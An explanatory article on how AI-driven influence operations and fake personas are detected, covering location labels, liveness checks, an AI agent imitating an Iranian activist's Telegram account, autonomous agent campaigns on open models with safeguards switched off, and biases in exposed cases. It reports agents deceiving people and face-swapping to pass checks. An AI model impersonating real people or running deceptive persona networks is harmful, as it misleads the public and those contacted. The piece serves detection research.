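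In November 2025, X began to show the country or region where it believes an account is based. Users quickly found popular accounts that posed as American supporters of President Trump but were labeled as based outside the United States. X acknowledged that some of its early labels were wrong. Privacy software and travel can also produce misleading labels, and an operator can make an account appear to be in the country it claims.

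A label is therefore useful evidence but a poor reason for a ban. Suppose half of foreign personas posing as Americans have a foreign label, as do 2 percent of genuine Americans, which gives a likelihood ratio of 25. If 1 percent of accounts claiming to be American are foreign personas, a foreign label raises the probability that an account is one of them to only 20 percent. The label also doesn't show whether a person or a model writes the posts. A British label would confirm very little about Ruth, since an operator in London would have one too.

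### Liveness checks

A platform that suspects an account can follow up with a liveness check, and X introduced one in October 2026. These checks typically ask a user to face a camera and perhaps turn their head, so software can tell a live face from a photograph. A liveness check is a better response to weak evidence than an immediate ban because a wrongly flagged person can clear the account in a minute or two.

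The face scan still leaves many mistakes. The earlier platform with a million accounts flagged 9,000 personas and 49,500 people. Suppose that 80 percent of those people complete the scan, and that the operators of 10 percent of the personas find somebody to sit for it. Then 8,100 personas and 9,900 people would fail. Precision rises from 15 to 45 percent, but a platform that suspended every account that failed would still suspend more people than personas. Some of those people would have no working camera, and others would have good reasons not to give a social media company a scan of their face.

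Passing the check proves only that a live person was present at that moment, not that the person wrote the posts. Matt Robb, whose Muse agent sold the keyboard in Toronto, would have passed easily while Muse was answering the buyer. The check may not prove even a live person's presence, since software can replace one face with another during a video call. According to OpenAI, one of the users behind the Hong Kong consulting firm asked ChatGPT how to install such a program. Finding a thousand faces would be expensive for an operator with a thousand accounts, though, so the check may deter large networks better than it detects a single careful persona.

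### An agent that impersonated an activist

In the case most relevant to long-term coherence, people linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group, had an AI agent imitate a real activist's personal Telegram account. The agent read about 8,400 of the activist's posts to learn how he wrote. The operators then told it in Persian that it was now the activist, and used it for live political conversations with his contacts. Anthropic believes the contacts did not know they were talking to an AI-assisted account.

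The agent had far more material than the models in the imitation studies. It also ran on a shared platform whose workspaces kept long-term memory files, including lists of banned words, approved sources and rules for managing accounts. With these files, the agent could produce content without a person directing each session, although a committee reviewed at least some of the work. Memory can evidently help an operator run a long campaign. Anthropic did not measure how often the agent made factual errors about the activist's life, or compare its style with his.

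The activist's friends could more easily have caught an error than Ruth's readers can, because they could have called him or asked about something that had happened in private. But they would have needed a reason to do so, and the WhatsApp experiment suggests that people readily excuse a friend's odd message. The operators left one public sign of automation when the impersonating accounts sent the same invented news headline to more than 30 contacts at once. Each contact saw only one copy, however, and Anthropic reports that it found the operation through its own investigations.

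### Campaigns run by agents

In the operations described so far, people usually chose the subjects and approved or distributed the posts. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026), a New York Times investigation published on 18 September, describes operations that were much more automated. US officials and security researchers told the newspaper that hundreds of agents had opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts about politics. The agents ran on Chinese models that anyone can download and modify, and in most cases the operators had switched off the safeguards.

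According to *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a longer reprint of the investigation, the Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans in major cities and had nearly 80,000 followers in the first half of 2026. They posted popular memes and criticism of the Republican Party, and tagged journalists and politicians. The follower count doesn't measure how many people believed the personas, since fake accounts can follow each other, but the personas lasted for months in front of a large audience.

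The officials called the campaigns crude but did not explain what had made them noticeable, so the investigation does not show whether the personas contradicted themselves, copied each other or opened too many accounts. It also quotes an August report in which Meta called the experiments with AI a "technically significant development". Meta identified Iranian and Israeli campaigns in that report but gave no details about them.

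A US security official and the company involved in one of the Israeli campaigns disagree about its purpose, but both describe agents running a very large number of false accounts. The official said that IntelEye, a company in Tel Aviv, had used agents to create thousands of accounts that discussed the coming Israeli election. Its co-founder, Maor Sellek, said the company had bought 10,000 accounts for defensive research, of which only about 1,000 worked (The Jerusalem Post's *NYT*, a summary of the investigation from September 2026). He also said that the agents' comments did little to increase engagement.

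### Why exposed operations are a biased sample

These reports cover only operations that somebody found and chose to publicize. Anthropic, for example, says it selected its most notable and novel cases. The reports therefore leave out careful operators who never raised suspicion and crude ones whom platforms removed without comment.

Model providers probably have the largest effect on which cases become public, because they can read prompts that nobody else sees. Suppose that 60 operations use a provider's hosted model and 40 run a downloaded model on their own machines. If investigators expose half of the first group and a tenth of the second, the public learns of 34 operations, 30 of which (88 percent) used a hosted model. A reader might then overestimate how many operators depend on hosted models, since two in five do not. The reader would also find that prompts and account records exposed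 most of the known operations, because investigators had those records.

A model run on private hardware leaves no logs with a provider. OpenAI learned about one large Chinese effort because a user with links to law enforcement asked ChatGPT to edit status reports about it. According to those reports, about 300 people in one province worked on influence operations, partly with Chinese models run locally. The posts that OpenAI matched to the effort did not seem to come from OpenAI's models, so it might never have connected them if the user had also edited the reports with a local model. The Russian operation behind the Social Research Center made a similar mistake. Its operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it for campaign content (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence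 Operations* (2026)).

The number of hidden operations is hard to estimate, even with the method ecologists use to estimate how many animals they have not seen. Under that method, if two companies independently find 20 operations each, and five are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 20/5, or 80. But these companies share leads. OpenAI's tip led Anthropic to the Kenyan operator, and OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation that began with WhatsApp. Shared leads put more operations on both lists, which makes the estimate too low. The estimate also leaves out operations that neither company could have seen.

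The bias also limits what the cases can show about incoherence. An investigator who has the operator's prompts does not need to compare a persona's statements over time and may never do so, so some of these personas could have contradicted themselves constantly but unnoticed. Many others had little biography to contradict, because they were bylines, news pages or accounts that posted short comments. Companies may also keep some signals secret so that operators cannot adapt to them. The r/changemyview accounts, which did tell detailed life stories, became public because the researchers who ran them informed the moderators.

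The cases therefore show that investigators can expose operations without relying on contradictions in a persona, but we can't estimate from them how many personas a search for contradictions would find. We also can't estimate the false positive rate, because nobody has published a comparable search of ordinary accounts alongside these cases.

### The cases compared

The table lists the first clue where the published accounts identify it. Otherwise it gives the main evidence they mention.

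| Case | Scale | Degree of autonomy | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| fox8, 2023 | 1,140 Twitter accounts | Apparently automated posting | Refusals posted by mistake, then links to the same websites |
| North Korean remote workers, 2025 | Many Claude accounts; number not given | People held the jobs with constant AI help | Public reporting and shared intelligence |
| "Manuel Godsin", February 2026 | 53 articles under one name | A person gave instructions and a model wrote | A lead from Meta; missing academic records supported it |
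| Rudnev campaign, February 2026 | At least six Facebook pages and various commenting accounts | People in several countries ordered text in batches | ChatGPT activity, text matches and page managers outside Argentina |
| Personas in US technology debates, June 2026 | Two groups of ChatGPT accounts; number not given | People ordered comments and images | Prompts in Chinese and links between X accounts |
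| Invented newsrooms, September 2026 | About 70 sites, 70 paired X accounts and over 250 commenting accounts | Automated writing and publishing for an agency | Near-identical articles within three minutes; a shared deployment |
| Malaysian platform, September 2026 | About 1,000 X accounts | Software managed accounts and people set targets | Anthropic's internal detections |
| Imitation of an Iranian activist, September 2026 | More than 30 contacts received one false headline | An agent with memory held conversations; a committee reviewed some work | Anthropic's internal investigations |
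| Iranian agent campaign, September 2026 | Nearly 80,000 followers | Agents opened accounts, posted and coordinated with little supervision | Not stated |
| IntelEye, September 2026 | About 1,000 working accounts, by the company's count | Agents controlled the accounts | Not stated |
| Bogus Bylines, October 2026 | Seven invented writers and almost 100 articles | People used a model to revise articles | OpenAI's investigation of ChatGPT accounts |
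| Social Research Center, October 2026 | One front organisation with real employees | Mostly human work; a model drafted internal reports | OpenAI's investigation of ChatGPT accounts |
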